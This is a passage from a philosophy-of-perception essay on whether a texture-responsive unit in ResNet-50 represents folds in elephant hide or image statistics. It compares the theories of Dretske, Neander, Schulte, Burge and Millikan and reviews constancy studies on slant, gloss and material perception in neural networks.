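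It is harder to say which function the unit has. Training rewarded only correct labels, so if the unit has the function of responding to hide, that is because responding to hide helped the network label images correctly. The theories treat this fact differently.

### Several routes to one state

Dretske illustrated the distality problem in 1986 with bacteria that live in water and cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down to sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above them leads them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. This is an error only if the magnets' function is to indicate sediment low in oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked correctly. The bacteria have only one way of detecting the sediment, so their biology gives no reason to prefer either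 description.

In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and the same internal state follows in either case. Since either the retinal image or the sound can produce the state, it isn't about either one alone. Someone could still say that it is about "this image or that sound". Dretske answered that some animals can keep learning new signs, such as the snake's smell. No finite list of stimuli then stays correct over the animal's life, and the snake is the only constant candidate for what the state is about.

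If the hide unit fires only for one arrangement of dark creases, it is like the bacteria. If it fires for the sharp creases of a sunlit flank and also for the soft grey blotches of that flank under cloud, it has at least two routes to detecting hide. But ResNet-50's filters stay fixed once training ends, so the set of pixel arrays that make the unit fire, though enormous, doesn't grow. Dretske's answer to someone who proposes a list of those arrays is therefore not available for the finished network.

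Someone could look instead at training, when the algorithm did keep recruiting new patterns. Garson thinks Dretske should have put his point in terms of the learning mechanism. The mechanism a whole species shares has the function of responding to whatever stimuli learning recruits, not to a particular list of stimuli. Similarly, all runs of the training algorithm recruit whatever predicts the label. But the recruited patterns then have the label in common rather than the hide, since a trunk, an ear or an inserted pixel that predicted the label could be recruited just as a wrinkle could. So if this argument gives distal content to anything in the network, it is probably to the "Indian elephant" score, which doesn't help someone who thinks the network represents texture.

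There are also doubts about whether Dretske's solution works for animals. It requires that new routes be learnable, which seems to rule out representation by innate senses. He appears to have dropped this as a general requirement two years later.

### Responding to one thing by means of another

On Neander's theory, a state in a sensory system represents a property if the system has the function of producing the state in response to that property. Light from a worm also makes the toad's cells fire, and Neander accepted that selection favoured responding to the light as well. She argued that the firing doesn't represent the light, because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the worm, and not the other way round. Garson restates this asymmetry in terms of information, saying that a worm-shaped retinal image carries information about a worm, but a worm doesn't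 carry information about the retinal image.

This favours the surface view. Responding to the wrinkly pattern was useful in training because hide had usually produced the pattern, and responding to hide was not a means of responding to the pattern, so the unit would represent hide. The theory doesn't require the unit to have several ways of detecting hide, so a unit that relied on a single image statistic could still represent it.

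But the chain of means continues past hide, because responding to hide was useful in training as a means of responding to elephants. Peter Schulte made a similar objection with an imaginary insect that turns red when it eats potassium. If toads evolved to snap at red insects because toads need potassium, Neander's asymmetry seems to imply that their visual cells represent potassium, although she wanted perceptual states to represent visible surface properties.

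Her theory has another condition that may prevent this, which is that a system responds to a property only if that property makes a causal difference. The toad's cells fire for a piece of cardboard with the worm's shape and movement but wouldn't fire for a worm that didn't look elongated, so they respond to shape and movement rather than to being a worm. On the same test, the hide unit doesn't respond to being an elephant, because it would fire for a bag made of elephant leather but not for an elephant under a smooth blanket.

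The test also has a result that may be a problem for the surface view. Wallpaper printed with a photograph of hide would make the unit fire too, and a flank whose folds hardly show in flat light might not. The response depends on whether the surface looks wrinkled to the camera. On this reading, the unit represents something distal, a surface with a wrinkled look, but not folds in skin. Firing for the wallpaper would then be no more of a mistake than the toad's reaction to cardboard.

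Neander's asymmetry may also be too permissive. When Malhotra and colleagues inserted pixels into photographs, they placed each pixel according to the category of the thing photographed. The pixel therefore depended on the category, and responding to it was a means of responding to, say, aeroplanes. By that standard, a unit that had learned to detect one pixel would apparently represent aeroplanes. If that seems wrong, the asymmetry can't be what separates a unit that represents hides from one that merely uses a convenient mark in the image.

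### Constancy, naturalness and immediacy

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, keeps Neander's idea that content depends on what a system has the function of responding to, but replaces her asymmetry with perceptual constancy. In his main example, quoted by Balthazar, a toad's cells respond to an elongated object 1 cm high whether it is distant and its image is 2 degrees high, or very close and its image is 32 degrees high. The object is the only external cause that qualifies as normal, because it is present every time the cells fire as they should, and no single type of retinal pattern is.

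As with Dretske's animal, someone could propose that the cells represent "an image 2 degrees high, or 3, or 4, and so on". Schulte's *naturalness* condition excludes this by requiring a state to represent the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. A property is disjunctive if its instances have nothing in common except that each fits one of a list of alternatives joined by "or". When several causes are equally natural, a further condition, *immediacy*, requires the state to represent the one nearest to it in the causal chain. In the potassium story, the toad's cells represent a red speck and not a potassium-rich snack.

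Suppose the imagined unit has constancy for texture, so that it fires for photographs of folded hide from near and far, in low sun and under cloud, but not for smooth skin. Then no single pattern of pixels is its normal cause, and a list of patterns would be disjunctive. The pictures share the folded surface. Immediacy favours the folds over the elephant, because the folds are closer to the unit in the causal chain. Naturalness arguably excludes "a surface with a wrinkled look", since that covers folds, prints of folds and anything else that looks similar. On Schulte's theory, such a unit would therefore represent the folds, as the surface view requires.

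Balthazar points out that constancy must have been at work while a system acquired its function, and that merely being capable of it isn't enough. If a species' ancestors had always lived in the same light, each surface would always have produced the same pattern in the eye, so the surface and the pattern would both have been present on every occasion that mattered for selection. For a network, this means that the training photographs must have shown hide under varied conditions. Researchers can check this because they have the photographs, whereas nobody can inspect the conditions in which toads evolved.

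Garson has three objections. The first is that constancy mechanisms are only one way to produce what Dretske had already described, a mapping from many stimuli to one state. The standard constancies each involve a single sense, such as sight, while Dretske's argument covers an animal that combines sight and hearing. Since Schulte's argument for constancy is the same as Dretske's argument for the wider class, Garson thinks nothing justifies restricting the account to constancy mechanisms. It is like proposing that knowledge must be justified true belief but giving only the reasons why it must be true belief. Garson considers the reply that Schulte is explaining only perception, and answers that a more general theory is better if it works.

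He also objects that the naturalness condition is ad hoc, because Schulte's theory gives the wrong answer without it and no deeper principle about content explains why it should hold. Dretske didn't need to add a principle, because he only observed that some animals can learn new signs without limit. Finally, Garson argues that the potassium case is an instance of the vertical problem. Everyone agrees that the toad represents the insect, and the dispute is only about which of the insect's properties it represents, which a solution to the distality problem doesn't have to settle.

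Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms are mistaken and that Garson's alternative is not viable. He raises an "empirical problem" and a "problem of changing response functions". The second presumably concerns what happens when an animal learns a new sign. If learning gives its sensory system a new function, then at any given time the system has the function of responding to a finite list of stimuli, and Dretske's open-endedness doesn't rule out that list.

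A finished network can't learn new signs, so Garson's preferred solution doesn't help in any case. The surface view has a better chance under Schulte's theory, but only if naturalness is a legitimate condition, which Garson denies in his second objection.

### If one simple statistic drives the unit

Schulte's argument for distal content starts from the claim that the nearer causes have nothing in common. Balthazar shows that this can be false even for a system with constancy. He describes a simple mechanism for seeing shades of grey, which assumes that the light is even and that the brightest region in view is white. For example, two surfaces fill the view, one reflecting all the light and the other reflecting half. Under light of strength 6, they send 6 and 3 units of light to the eye, and under light of strength 3, they send 3 and 1.5. In both cases the first region is the brightest and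 is twice as bright as the second, so the mechanism gives the same responses, white and middle grey.

This is constancy, since the response follows the surfaces while the light reaching the eye changes. But whenever the mechanism correctly responds "white", the image contains a region brighter than any other. When the light is uneven, so that the white surface receives 3 units and the grey one 9, the eye receives 3 units from the white surface and 4.5 from the grey, and the mechanism wrongly responds "white" to the grey surface. The response follows the brightest region of the image even when that region isn't the white surface. Balthazar argues that more realistic models of colour constancy also use a feature of the image, though a more complicated one, as a stand-in for the surface.

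The hide unit could work in the same way. Suppose that one feature map in an earlier layer responds to thin dark lines and another to pale patches with a dark border. Let $F_{1k}$ and $F_{2k}$ be their values at position $k$, and let the unit compute

$$s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k} F_{1k}F_{2k},$$

where $M$ is the number of positions. This is one entry of a Gram matrix, scaled by the number of positions. The unit fires when $s$ is above 2.5.

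Suppose two small pictures show the same hide, one in sun and one under cloud, with four positions each. In the first, the line values are 2, 0, 2, 0 and the patch values are 3, 1, 3, 1, so $s = (6+0+6+0)/4 = 3$. In the second, the line values are 0, 3, 0, 1 and the patch values are 1, 3, 2, 3, so $s = (0+9+0+3)/4 = 3$. The feature maps differ at every position, but the unit fires for both pictures because both have $s$ above 2.5, as does every other picture that makes it fire. A person who looked at the pixels might miss this shared property and conclude that only the hide could explain the common response.

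This undermines Schulte's claim that no single type of proximal pattern is the normal cause of this unit's response, because "an image with $s$ above 2.5" is a single type. The naturalness condition no longer excludes the proximal candidate, which is one inequality rather than a list of alternatives. If the hide and the statistic are equally natural, immediacy selects the statistic, because it is nearer to the unit. Balthazar draws the milder conclusion that the content is indeterminate. In either case, the theory gives no reason to say that the unit represents folds. And if the unit has no constancy, because $s$ falls below the threshold whenever the camera moves back, then on Schulte's theory it isn't a perceptual representation.

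The distal candidate may even become the disjunctive one. If the training photographs include bark and dried mud that also bring $s$ above 2.5, and the network has learned to correct for this elsewhere, then the surfaces that normally make the unit fire are "hide, or bark, or dried mud", and the image statistic is what they have in common.

### Every response is some function of the pixels

This test also seems to prove too much. ResNet-50 computes every value from the pixels. However sophisticated a unit is, the images that make it fire all satisfy one condition, which is that the network's calculation gives a value above the threshold. If that condition counts as one proximal type, no unit in any network could have distal content. The same would be true of a neuron in the visual system, whose firing is some function of what has happened at the retinas and the current state of the brain.

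So the test depends entirely on a distinction between natural and unnatural functions of the pixels, and it is unclear how to apply Schulte's gloss on "natural", "least disjunctive", to functions. Whether a condition looks like a list depends on the vocabulary available. The definition of the statistic $s$ is short if one can refer to feature maps, but it could be very long if written out in terms of pixel values. Conversely, anyone can shorten a list of ten thousand unrelated pictures by inventing a word for them.

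One could require a description of the image pattern that mentions neither the network nor the surface. "The brightest region in an image" and "the proportion of an image in shadow" meet this standard, but "whatever makes this unit fire" does not. The proximal candidate would then be strong if a short description of this kind picked out the images that make the unit fire, and weak if the only accurate description were the network itself, with its millions of parameters.

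This makes the question partly empirical and a matter of degree. Researchers would use pictures that fit a short image description but show no folds, or show folds but don't fit the description, and compare how well the description and the presence of folds each predict the unit's firing. They could still get the answer wrong, because failing to find a short description doesn't show that there is none.

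The distal property may also not be more natural than the image pattern. Balthazar considers the suggestion that a surface's colour is more natural than a relation between parts of an image because the colour belongs to the surface alone. He answers that whether a material absorbs light of a given energy also depends on a relation, the gap between an electron's energy and that of an empty state it could move to. Identifying the colour with the surface's disposition to reflect certain proportions of light also seems to make it disjunctive, since many different physical structures can give a surface that disposition. The texture of elephant hide is no tidier, since a calf's hide differs in texture from an old bull's.

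The standard would also apply to people. In the roughness experiments, image measures such as the amount of shadow partly predicted observers' judgements. If one of these measures had predicted the judgements perfectly, the standard would count against saying that people perceive roughness, just as it counts against the hide unit.

### Burge on where perception begins

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge separates perception, which represents the environment accurately or inaccurately, from sensory registration, which doesn't represent anything. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he takes constancies to be "certainly sufficient" for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. In his view, perception differs from registration because scientists can't explain perception without mentioning accuracy. Calling an amoeba's reaction to light accurate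 or inaccurate adds nothing to the explanation of that reaction.

Burge's view therefore favours distal content for a unit with constancy, without any comparison of naturalness. The mechanism that treats the brightest region as white would count as perceiving, because he thinks all constancies rely on what is likely in the environment. This conflicts with Balthazar's version of Schulte's theory. If a single statistic gave the hide unit the same response at many distances and in many lights, that response would be a perception of the surface by Burge's criterion, but its content would be proximal or indeterminate under Schulte's conditions.

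Burge also holds that perceptual systems represent a small range of attributes, such as shape, brightness and colour, and that representing something as a piano or a teacup takes further capacities. On this view, the unit could perhaps represent relief, but it could not represent something as an elephant.

Burge denies that accuracy depends on fulfilling a function. Frequent false alarms from a predator detector might benefit an animal by making it stronger and more agile, but they would still be inaccurate. So rewarding labels and not folds in training doesn't by itself stop the unit from representing folds. But according to Adams and Maher, Burge does require a sensory state to have an evolved biological function of indicating something. Taken literally, this excludes every network, whatever constancies it has, because networks are trained and not evolved. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual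 representations*, rejects Burge's separation of accuracy from function and argues that some of Burge's insights can be combined with a function-based theory. That would reopen the question for networks if training can supply functions.

Adams and Maher deny that constancy is sufficient for representation. Drawing on the philosopher John Haugeland, they argue that if a mere sensory response isn't a representation, a constancy mechanism isn't one either, because the two don't differ enough. The mechanism turns more varied input into one response, but that response still follows laws. They add that constancy mechanisms represent only derivatively, and compare them to a fossil of a dinosaur's thigh bone. The fossil's size carries information about the bone, and someone who takes surrounding rock for part of the fossil will misjudge the bone, but the mistake is the person's, not the fossil's.

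The comparison fits the hide unit fairly well. When the unit fires for wallpaper, researchers who have named it an elephant-skin detector will call this an error. If they had named it a wrinkle-pattern detector, it would be less clear that anything had gone wrong. The training labels don't remove the difficulty, because people supplied those too. A supporter of Burge could reply that explanations of human vision have to refer to accuracy whether or not anyone names the visual states, so the test for a network is whether explanations of its behaviour have to as well.

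### Where the theories disagree about the unit

Ruth Millikan's theory, which Neander and Schulte reject for perception, gives another answer. On her theory, a representation's content is what had to be the case for the systems that use it to do their job in the way that led selection or learning to preserve them. A frog's tongue-snapping mechanism feeds the frog only if food is there, so the signal that triggers it means "food". Neither a retinal image nor reflected light would feed a frog, so the theory easily explains why the signal represents the food instead of either of those. In ResNet-50, the later stages use the hide unit to raise or lower the label scores, and they succeeded in training when the photograph showed an elephant, so the unit would represent an elephant.

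The table shows what each theory most plausibly implies, assuming that training can supply functions. The last two columns cover two photographs, one of a bag made of elephant leather and one of wallpaper printed with a hide pattern.

| Theory | What the unit's firing represents | Is firing for the bag a mistake? | Is firing for the wallpaper a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliasmith | The image pattern | No | No |
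| Dretske, after training | Nothing determinate | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Neander | A surface with a wrinkled look | No | No |
| Schulte, if one simple statistic drives the unit | The image pattern, or nothing determinate | No | No |
| Schulte, if the unit has constancy and no simple statistic drives it | Folds in a surface | No | Yes |
| Burge, if the unit has constancy | Folds in a surface | No | Yes |
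| Millikan | An elephant | Yes | Yes |

Only the two rows with "folds in a surface" assign the unit the content that the surface view needs, and both require constancy. Neander's theory gives the unit a distal object without constancy, but attributes to that object only properties that a printed sheet could also have. Millikan's theory also gives the unit a distal object, but it leaves texture out of the content.

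Critics of Millikan have made a similar point with Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, imaginary creatures that evolve a liking for red. Every morning they climb a hill to see something red, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley below. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things cause in them means "no snorf here", although they might never have seen a snorf and would run towards a red flag among several snorf. Pietroski thinks the state clearly means "red". Someone explaining why ResNet-50 labels a leather bag "Indian elephant" has the same reason to describe the unit by what it responds to, because "the unit detected an elephant" doesn't explain the error.

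The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different ascriptions of content may suit different theoretical purposes. In mainstream theories of vision, a system represents an object's surface features before deeper properties such as being food, and Neander and Schulte object that Millikan's theory can skip the earlier stage. An engineer checking whether the network's final answer is right can describe the unit by its contribution to "Indian elephant", but a psychologist studying how the network reaches that answer needs to know whether the unit responds to folds or to an image statistic.

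## Whether a network's texture response follows the surface when the image changes

If researchers vary a surface and its image independently, they can test whether a unit like the hide unit has constancy and whether a simple image statistic drives it.

### Changing the image, then changing the surface

In the first condition, the experimenters change the image of the sheet of leather with a bump every 5 mm by photographing it from 0.5 m and 2 m, face on and turned by 60 degrees, under a high lamp and a low one. In the second condition, they change the surface but keep the image statistics the same. For example, leather with a bump every 1.25 mm has the same period in pixels at 0.5 m as the 5 mm leather has at 2 m. A flat card with printed stripes can also have the same contrast as a ridged sheet under one particular lamp.

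The two views of texture lead to opposite predictions:

| | Same surface, different image | Same image statistics, different surface |
|---|---|---|
| If the network tracks the surface | Response stays the same | Response changes |
| If the network tracks an image pattern | Response changes | Response stays the same |

The experiment needs both conditions because a program that always gives the same output would do well in the first, and a program that reacts to any difference, even a speck of dust on the lens, would do well in the second.

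The pictures also have to show more than the leather, since no observer could tell the two leathers apart if they filled the frame. The image statistics should match only within the leather, and the rest of the picture should indicate the distance or the light, for example with a hand on a tabletop or the shadow of a pencil. The camera must also resolve the bumps. With a longer lens, whose focal length is 4,000 pixels, the 5 mm bumps repeat every 10 pixels at 2 m and every 40 pixels at 0.5 m.

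ResNet-50 has no output for pebbled leather, so its labels are of little use here. The experimenters could instead record the activity of a late layer when the network is shown the 5 mm leather at 2 m. They would then show it leathers at 0.5 m, with spacings from 1 mm to 6 mm and identical surroundings, and take the spacing that produces the most similar activity as the network's match. Ho and colleagues used much the same method to match rough sheets for people, except that their observers chose between the sheets themselves.

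### Scoring a match

Few matches are likely to fall exactly where either view predicts. The Brunswik ratio, named after the psychologist Egon Brunswik, measures where a match lies between the two:

$$\text{Brunswik ratio} = \frac{\text{response} - \text{proximal match}}{\text{distal match} - \text{proximal match}}.$$

The distal match is the answer that would be right about the surface, and the proximal match is the answer that would reproduce the image. For the 5 mm leather at 2 m, matched at 0.5 m, the distal match is 5 mm. The proximal match is 1.25 mm, because at a quarter of the distance a quarter of the spacing gives the same period in pixels. If the network's match is 4 mm, the ratio is

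$$\frac{4 - 1.25}{5 - 1.25} = \frac{2.75}{3.75} \approx 0.73.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the response followed the surface completely, and 0 means that it followed the image.

The same formula works when the lighting changes. Suppose a lamp 60 degrees from overhead lights the sheet of ridges with sides tilted 10 degrees, and the network has to match it with a sheet lit from 30 degrees from overhead. The distal match is 10 degrees. The proximal match is about 28 degrees, because ridges must be steeper to produce the same contrast under the higher lamp. A match of 19 degrees would score 0.5.

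A score from one leather can be misleading, because a network that always gives 5 mm as its match gets a perfect 1 for the 5 mm leather. Experimenters should use several leathers, so that scatter in the scores would reveal the fixed response. At 2 m, the same network would score 1.89 for a 3 mm leather, whose proximal match is 0.75 mm, and 0.5 for an 8 mm leather.

The score also depends on the choice of proximal match. An image of bumps under a low lamp has a contrast, a proportion of shadow and a set of Gram matrices, and matching each could require a different relief. A network could score 0.9 when the experimenters match contrast and much less when they match the statistic that drives its response. A middling score also wouldn't distinguish the network from people, because observers in the roughness experiments only partly corrected for the lamp.

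A short search found no study that tested surface texture under both conditions or measured how a network's response to one texture changes with viewing distance. The closest studies are about slant, gloss and material recognition.

### Polka dots on folded surfaces

A system that can't separate a surface's slant from its markings may confuse round bumps on a tilted sheet with oval bumps on an upright one. *On Human-like Biases in Convolutional Neural Networks for the Perception of Slant* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used rendered pictures of two flat faces meeting in a ridge or a valley, covered with random polka dots. The pictures had no shading, so only the size, shape and density of the dots indicated the slant. They covered 200 combinations of slant, fold direction and field of view (the angle the picture takes in), with ten random dot patterns for each.

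Some of their networks were autoencoders, which learn without labels to compress a picture into a set of numbers, 64 in this case, and rebuild the picture from them. The researchers found the flat boundary that best separated ridges from valleys in the space of these numbers, and used a picture's distance from that boundary as the network's signal of slant.

The field of view made a large difference to that signal even for surfaces with the same physical slant, so the signal did not follow the surface alone. In a statistical model that included both, each extra degree of slant raised the signal for valleys by 0.043, and each extra degree of field of view raised it by 0.125. For ridges the figures were 0.056 and 0.075. The signal also correlated strongly with simple measurements of the dots in the image, at 0.95 for the range of their density across the picture.

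By the standard of the first condition this is poor constancy, but people make the same errors, seeing more slant in a wider field of view and more in ridges than in valleys. Wang and colleagues warn that similar errors don't imply a similar mechanism. They also point out that the comparison is flawed because people in the original experiment sat at the correct distance for each picture, while the network received every picture at 256 by 256 pixels, which is like looking at a wide-angle photograph from the wrong distance.

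A second set of 10,000 pictures tests texture more directly by varying how regularly the dots are arranged on the surface, from a perfect grid to strong disorder. This regularity belongs to the surface's markings and stays the same when the surface tilts. Three of the four autoencoders grouped the pictures by regularity even though slant and field of view also varied. The fourth, which had connections that carried fine detail around the 64 numbers, did not. So at least some networks represent a property of the markings across a range of views. But in those three, the slant signal was also stronger for more regular dots, so they had not fully separated the markings from the slant.

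Networks that learned from the true slants did much better. Their predictions had no significant average error and no difference between ridges and valleys. The test pictures had new dots but came from the same 200 combinations as the training pictures.

### Models that can't put the slant into words

Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, gave the same kind of picture to vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures in text. When asked for the slant, the models mostly gave one of a few angles, usually 0 or 45 degrees in either direction, whatever the picture showed. Often a single angle made up over half of a model's answers. The models told ridges from valleys with about 50% accuracy, which is chance. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not help.

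The models' answers were a poor guide to the information in their internal activity. Qwen2.5-VL processes pictures with a vision transformer, a network that cuts each picture into small squares and passes information between them. The researchers fitted simple linear formulas to predict two kinds of slant from this network's activity. *Optical slant* is the angle between the line of sight and the surface's perpendicular, which the gradient of the dots reveals almost directly. *Physical slant* is the angle between the surface and a plane facing the viewer, and working it out also requires the field of view and the direction of the fold. In the first of 32 layers, the formulas accounted for 99% of the variance in optical slant but only 33% in physical slant. By about the eighteenth layer, the figure for physical slant had risen to 88%.

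This looks like a progression from a quantity close to the image towards one that belongs to the scene, but the rise in the figure for physical slant is weaker evidence than it seems. The slants must have been positive for one direction of fold and negative for the other, because the reported average error of 14.5 degrees would otherwise be too large for the reported fit. If the design's values were evenly spaced, a program that used only the direction of the fold, and predicted the average slant for that direction, would account for about 93% of the variance. The best layers of the four models in the study reached between 88% and 94%, so much of the score may come from telling ridges from valleys. Separate formulas recovered optical slant, field of view and direction of fold well, so the quantities needed to work out physical slant were present, whether or not the model combined them.

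Further training on labelled pictures reduced Qwen's average error from 48.3 to 4.7 degrees, although its answers still clustered on particular values. Tests of texture constancy in such models should examine internal activity as well as answers, because a model might fail to judge whether two leathers match for reasons unrelated to their texture.

### Fur on solid objects

Researchers can use computer graphics to repeat the original conflict test with textures that belong to modelled surfaces. An early example is *3DB* (2021), a system for testing classifiers on rendered scenes, which combined eight three-dimensional models with seven animal-skin textures. Among the pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly with the original texture, the new skins reduced accuracy by 90% to 95%. This confirms that texture can override shape outside style transfer, but the score only measures whether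 the classifier still named the object, not whether its response to a given skin stayed the same when the view changed.

In the larger experiment by Baker and colleagues, people classified the texture-swapped objects by shape much better than any of the networks did. The gap was smaller when the pictures included shading and attached shadows, so these three-dimensional cues reduced the networks' texture bias. Shading helped people mostly with unusual views, where the outline is least informative, but it helped the networks most with familiar views. Baker and colleagues argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks use it as "another surface-level cue like texture".

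The pattern fits that interpretation, but it could also arise because ordinary photographs show most objects from typical angles. Networks trained on them may recognise so little from an unusual angle that no extra cue could help much. The conference abstract gives no accuracy figures, so it's hard to judge how likely this is. The experiment switched shading on and off, but a more direct test of constancy would be to move the lamp over the same fur and check whether the texture response stayed the same.

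*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* provides some evidence that texture responses survive a change of pose. It varied the shape, texture and pose of novel objects independently, and compared networks with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. Both the networks and the cortex grouped pictures by texture more than by shape. Grouping the same texture across different shapes shows some of the stability that the first condition requires. But the same texture on another object usually keeps many of its image statistics, so the result is also what one would expect if both systems responded to those statistics.

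### Gloss in new light

Researchers have gone furthest with gloss. It differs from relief and pigment but poses the same problem, because the pattern of highlights changes with the surface's shape and lighting. Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, rendered 10,000 pictures of bumpy surfaces, some glossy and some nearly matt, in six lighting environments. Their network learned without labels to summarise each picture in ten numbers and to predict its pixels. A linear classifier given only those ten numbers correctly identified the surface as glossy or matt in 99.3% of new pictures. The lighting and the depth of relief could also be recovered from those numbers.

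This separation also held for surfaces with shapes and lighting that were new to the network. Its gloss signal predicted their true reflectance about as well as it did for familiar shapes, with an average $R^2$ of 0.79.

Its constancy was far from perfect. The researchers made 20 series of pictures in which only the depth of relief increased, so an observer with perfect constancy would see the same gloss throughout. People usually judged the bumpier surfaces glossier, and in seven of the series they judged an intermediate relief glossiest. The network's signal had the same general pattern as people's judgements in 18 of the 20 series. A second network, trained with labels to tell glossy from matt, did so with 99.4% accuracy but mostly predicted the opposite errors. Storrs and colleagues chose series for which both networks predicted errors, so these results don't show how common such errors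 are.

The network also seemed to rely on measurable features of the image. Its gloss signal fell when the researchers made the highlights smaller, blurrier or fainter. The network sorted many photographs of real surfaces correctly but failed on fabrics with high-contrast patterns, possibly because pale marks on dark cloth resemble highlights on a dark shiny surface. If so, the fabrics happened to meet the second condition, in which the image statistics are similar but the surface is different, and the response followed the image. But Storrs and colleagues say only that such fabrics were far outside the training data, and the network could have failed on them for some other reason.

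Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026), in *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, used a wider range of conditions, with 36 shapes, 36 lighting environments and three viewpoints for each pairing. They trained networks to predict the true reflectance and tested them on shapes or lighting environments left out of training. Small networks did only moderately well, but an 18-layer ResNet trained with about 380,000 extra images of other shapes and lighting reached a correlation of about 0.9 with the true reflectance.

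This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a network can follow a property of a surface while the image changes. Reflectance varied at random across the pictures, so a response that mostly followed the lighting or the shape could not have reached 0.9. The test did not include pairs of pictures made to have the same image statistics but different reflectances. It also shows what a network can do when it is trained on reflectance, whereas ResNet-50 was trained only on object labels.

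The human results fit poorly with the view that constancy is the difference between people and networks. The 295 observers agreed closely with one another, but their average judgements correlated only 0.52 with the true reflectance. The researchers then trained a network with a single filter, 15 pixels wide, to predict people's judgements. This network computes a very simple image statistic: it slides the filter over the picture, takes the highest value and adds a constant. Its predictions correlated 0.65 with people's judgements, compared with less than 0.5 for the ResNet trained on reflectance. On photographs of 185 real materials, the single filter separated those people call glossy from those they call matt with 91.9% accuracy, although the researchers chose the dividing line that worked best on those same photographs.

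So people's gloss judgements depend heavily on something close to the image, at least for single pictures of unfamiliar objects on a grey background. If this dependence meant that a network did not perceive surfaces, it would be hard to argue that people do. Morimoto and colleagues caution that judging pictures differs from seeing gloss on real, moving objects, where people have more information.

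### Finding the same material on another object

The most recent tests of these questions use vision-language models. In *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026), people and twelve such models saw a rendered object and chose which of two others had the same material. The two candidates had the same shape and lighting, but either their shape or their lighting differed from the first object's. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the results for the best model, Qwen3.8-27B.

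| What changed | People | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Shape | 83.1% | 74.1% |

The best model was slightly better than people when the lighting changed but clearly worse when the shape changed. The weakest models performed at chance.

This is a reasonable test of the first condition for materials, but it omits the second. Both candidates have undergone the same change of light or shape, and nothing makes the wrong one resemble the reference more closely. A model that picked the candidate with the most similar image statistics could therefore often be right. A stricter trial would offer one candidate of the same material with different image statistics and another of a different material with the same statistics. The model's choice would then show whether it tracked surfaces or matched statistics.

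Another task in the same study shows that a stable response can be misleading, because some of Qwen's apparent constancy may come from a habit of answering "same". When two objects had the same material properties but different shapes, Qwen reported a difference in gloss 22% of the time and people 36.6%, so Qwen appeared to have better constancy. But it was also too ready to call different materials the same. Even when it had judged two objects to differ in both gloss and metallic appearance, it said they were made of the same material in 39.5% of cases, compared with 14% for people.

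Distance and slant did not vary in these pictures. Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, used more varied scenes and placed the material on a different object in a different environment. They report that leading models approached human performance on materials in three-dimensional scenes but fell far below it on flat textures. They found the same pattern in CLIP and in DINO, a vision model trained without captions.

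This result is surprising for models that rely on image statistics, since matching two patches of flat texture requires little else. Perhaps the models identify a familiar material, such as marble or rust, and match the category, which would not help with an abstract pattern that has no name. Eppel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about shapes, which the models recognised better when they belonged to a nameable class of object. That two things are both marble is a fact about their surfaces, but a model could detect this without registering whether their veins are equally wide. The leather test would measure that sort of difference.

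The closest evidence on the effect of distance concerns object size. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave 155 models questions about colour, size and shape constancy, many of them based on photographs. Average accuracy was 72% for shape, 59% for colour and 58% for size. Matching leather seen at two distances also requires allowing for distance, so the low size score is some reason to expect difficulty with texture. Larger models did better, especially on size, and models have improved since, so the averages are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

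### A rule, or more stored patterns

Sun and colleagues ask whether the models have "functional constancy", a real invariance to physical changes, or "merely correlational constancy" that comes from the breadth of their training data. The same question applies to any network that succeeds after training on varied views.

Suppose a network learns to tell 5 mm leather from 3 mm leather in photographs taken at 0.5 m, 1 m and 2 m through the longer lens. The 5 mm bumps repeat every 40, 20 and 10 pixels at these distances, and the 3 mm bumps every 24, 12 and 6. The network could estimate the distance from the surroundings and correct the period for it, or it could store the six periods with the right answer for each. Testing it on new photographs at the same three distances won't show which method it uses, because both get every answer right.

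At 1.5 m, the 5 mm bumps repeat every 13.3 pixels. The nearest stored period is 12, which belongs to the 3 mm leather, so matching stored patterns gives the wrong answer while correcting for distance still gives the right one. But if the training photographs had covered every distance from 0.5 m to 2 m in steps of a few centimetres, and the network had stored each period together with signs of the distance, it would make few mistakes in that range. Tests at distances beyond the range are therefore more informative, as long as the camera still resolves the bumps.

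An even more informative test withholds a combination of material and distance from training. The network could be trained on leather at every distance but on elephant hide only from close up, then tested on hide from far away. If it has learned how distance changes images in general, what it learned from leather should carry over to hide, but if it has only stored patterns, it would have none for distant hide.

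The networks that estimated slant accurately have not passed a test of this kind. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their networks on pictures with the same 200 combinations of slant, fold and field of view, and so did Wang and colleagues. The networks could have succeeded by correcting for the field of view or by learning 200 kinds of dot pattern.

The gloss networks offer better evidence because their tests included shapes and lighting that were absent from training. But success on one withheld set doesn't guarantee success on another. Morimoto and colleagues took a deep network that another group had trained on 42,120 pictures to predict people's gloss ratings, and tested it on their own pictures. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with people's judgements.

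Wide generalisation would make memorised patterns an unlikely explanation, but the unit could still be responding to a single image statistic that stays constant across the test conditions. The hide unit that fires whenever the statistic $s$ exceeds 2.5 could generalise to new distances and new light if $s$ were stable enough. To check, researchers could render cracked mud with $s$ above 2.5 and folded hide with $s$ below it. If the unit fired for the mud and not for the hide, its constant response across conditions would have come from the statistic.
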